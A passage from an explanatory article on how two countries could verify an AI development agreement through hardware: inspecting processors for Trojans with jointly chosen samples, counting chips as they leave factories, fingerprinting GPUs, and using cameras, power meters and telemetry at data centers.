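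They would then have to confirm that the finished processors match the design. This is much more realistic for a small, slow chip than for a GPU. Puschner and colleagues missed changes only on the most modern of their four test chips. If the processor's job doesn't require the latest technology, the two countries could choose an old manufacturing process and leave out gates that look alike. The most sensitive circuits would still need slower and more expensive inspection.

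The country that doesn't manufacture the processors should help choose the samples. Suppose China makes 10,000 processors. After delivery, China and the United States both contribute to a random number that selects 300, and laboratories in each country take apart 150 of them. China can't steer the selection toward good chips, and the United States can't claim to have found a Trojan without showing the chip. Both countries would put seals on the remaining processors and install them together.

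According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, governments that trusted a processor attached to the accelerator could use it to enforce their rules wherever the chips were. By the survey's estimate, adding a location check to a working FlexHEG would probably be easy and take less than a year. Building a device that withstands an owner with a state's resources is harder and may require new AI chips.

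#### Inspections and counting chips

Inspectors can start with chips that already exist. They would need to know how many there are, because even a perfect inspection of declared data centers would reveal nothing about an undeclared one. As a warning, Avellar and Grunewald cite the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which relied heavily on routine checks of facilities in the 1980s. This contributed to its failure to detect Iraq's secret nuclear weapons program. The IAEA later began to consider a much broader range of information about each country.

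*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* counts fewer than two dozen factories worldwide that could make chips more advanced than 14 nanometers in 2023. If inspectors counted advanced chips as they left those factories, a country would find it harder to assemble a large secret cluster. Inspectors would still have to estimate how many chips each country already had, and smuggling makes those estimates unreliable. AI Frontiers cites a figure of 100,000 controlled GPUs smuggled into China in 2024, with a plausible range from tens of thousands to a million.

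The fingerprints that Tee and Happel developed might be more useful for verifying a treaty than for measuring distance. Inspectors from both countries could record a GPU's fingerprint during a visit and check a year later that the same GPU was still there, without relying on keys from NVIDIA or Huawei. They could run the program on site, so the 2.9 seconds it takes would no longer matter. The method would need testing on many more than 24 GPUs, and on chips whose owner was trying to make them imitate other chips.

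#### Sensors outside the chip

Cameras could watch the racks between visits. The IAEA already uses cameras in containers designed to reveal tampering. *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property* (Aarne, 2025) proposes connecting such cameras and the building's access records with attestation from the computers, so that outsiders can check the whole data center. Convincing fake video is now easy to generate, so each camera should sign its recordings and stand in view of another camera. Avellar and Grunewald also mention laser scanners that detect movement across a boundary, which fake video alone would not fool.

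Power meters are easier for both sides to accept, because they are simple and reveal little about the model running in the building. If a country declares that 50,000 accelerators are idle while their building draws nearly full power, inspectors know something is wrong. But a prohibited training run and a permitted one may use similar amounts of electricity.

Measurements from the GPU can give more detail. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) studies whether timing and memory behavior can provide evidence of how a GPU is being used. A rival would probably want its own staff present for such measurements, because the machine's owner controls the software that reports them. The traffic recorder that Cankaya and colleagues proposed partly avoids this problem because it sits outside the servers.

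Each country could build its own sensors and hand over a few, chosen at random, for the other to take apart. Each could then look for hidden transmitters without trusting the other's factories. They could begin with meters, cameras and visits to declared sites while engineers develop the more demanding processors.

Military data centers would be the hardest to include in an agreement. Neither country is likely to let the other's inspectors or sensors near accelerators it uses to analyze intelligence, yet exempting those sites would leave an obvious place for a prohibited training run. The two countries might cap the number of accelerators at exempt sites and count the chips on their way in. That would limit what each could do in secret, as long as neither had stocked its sites before the counting began.
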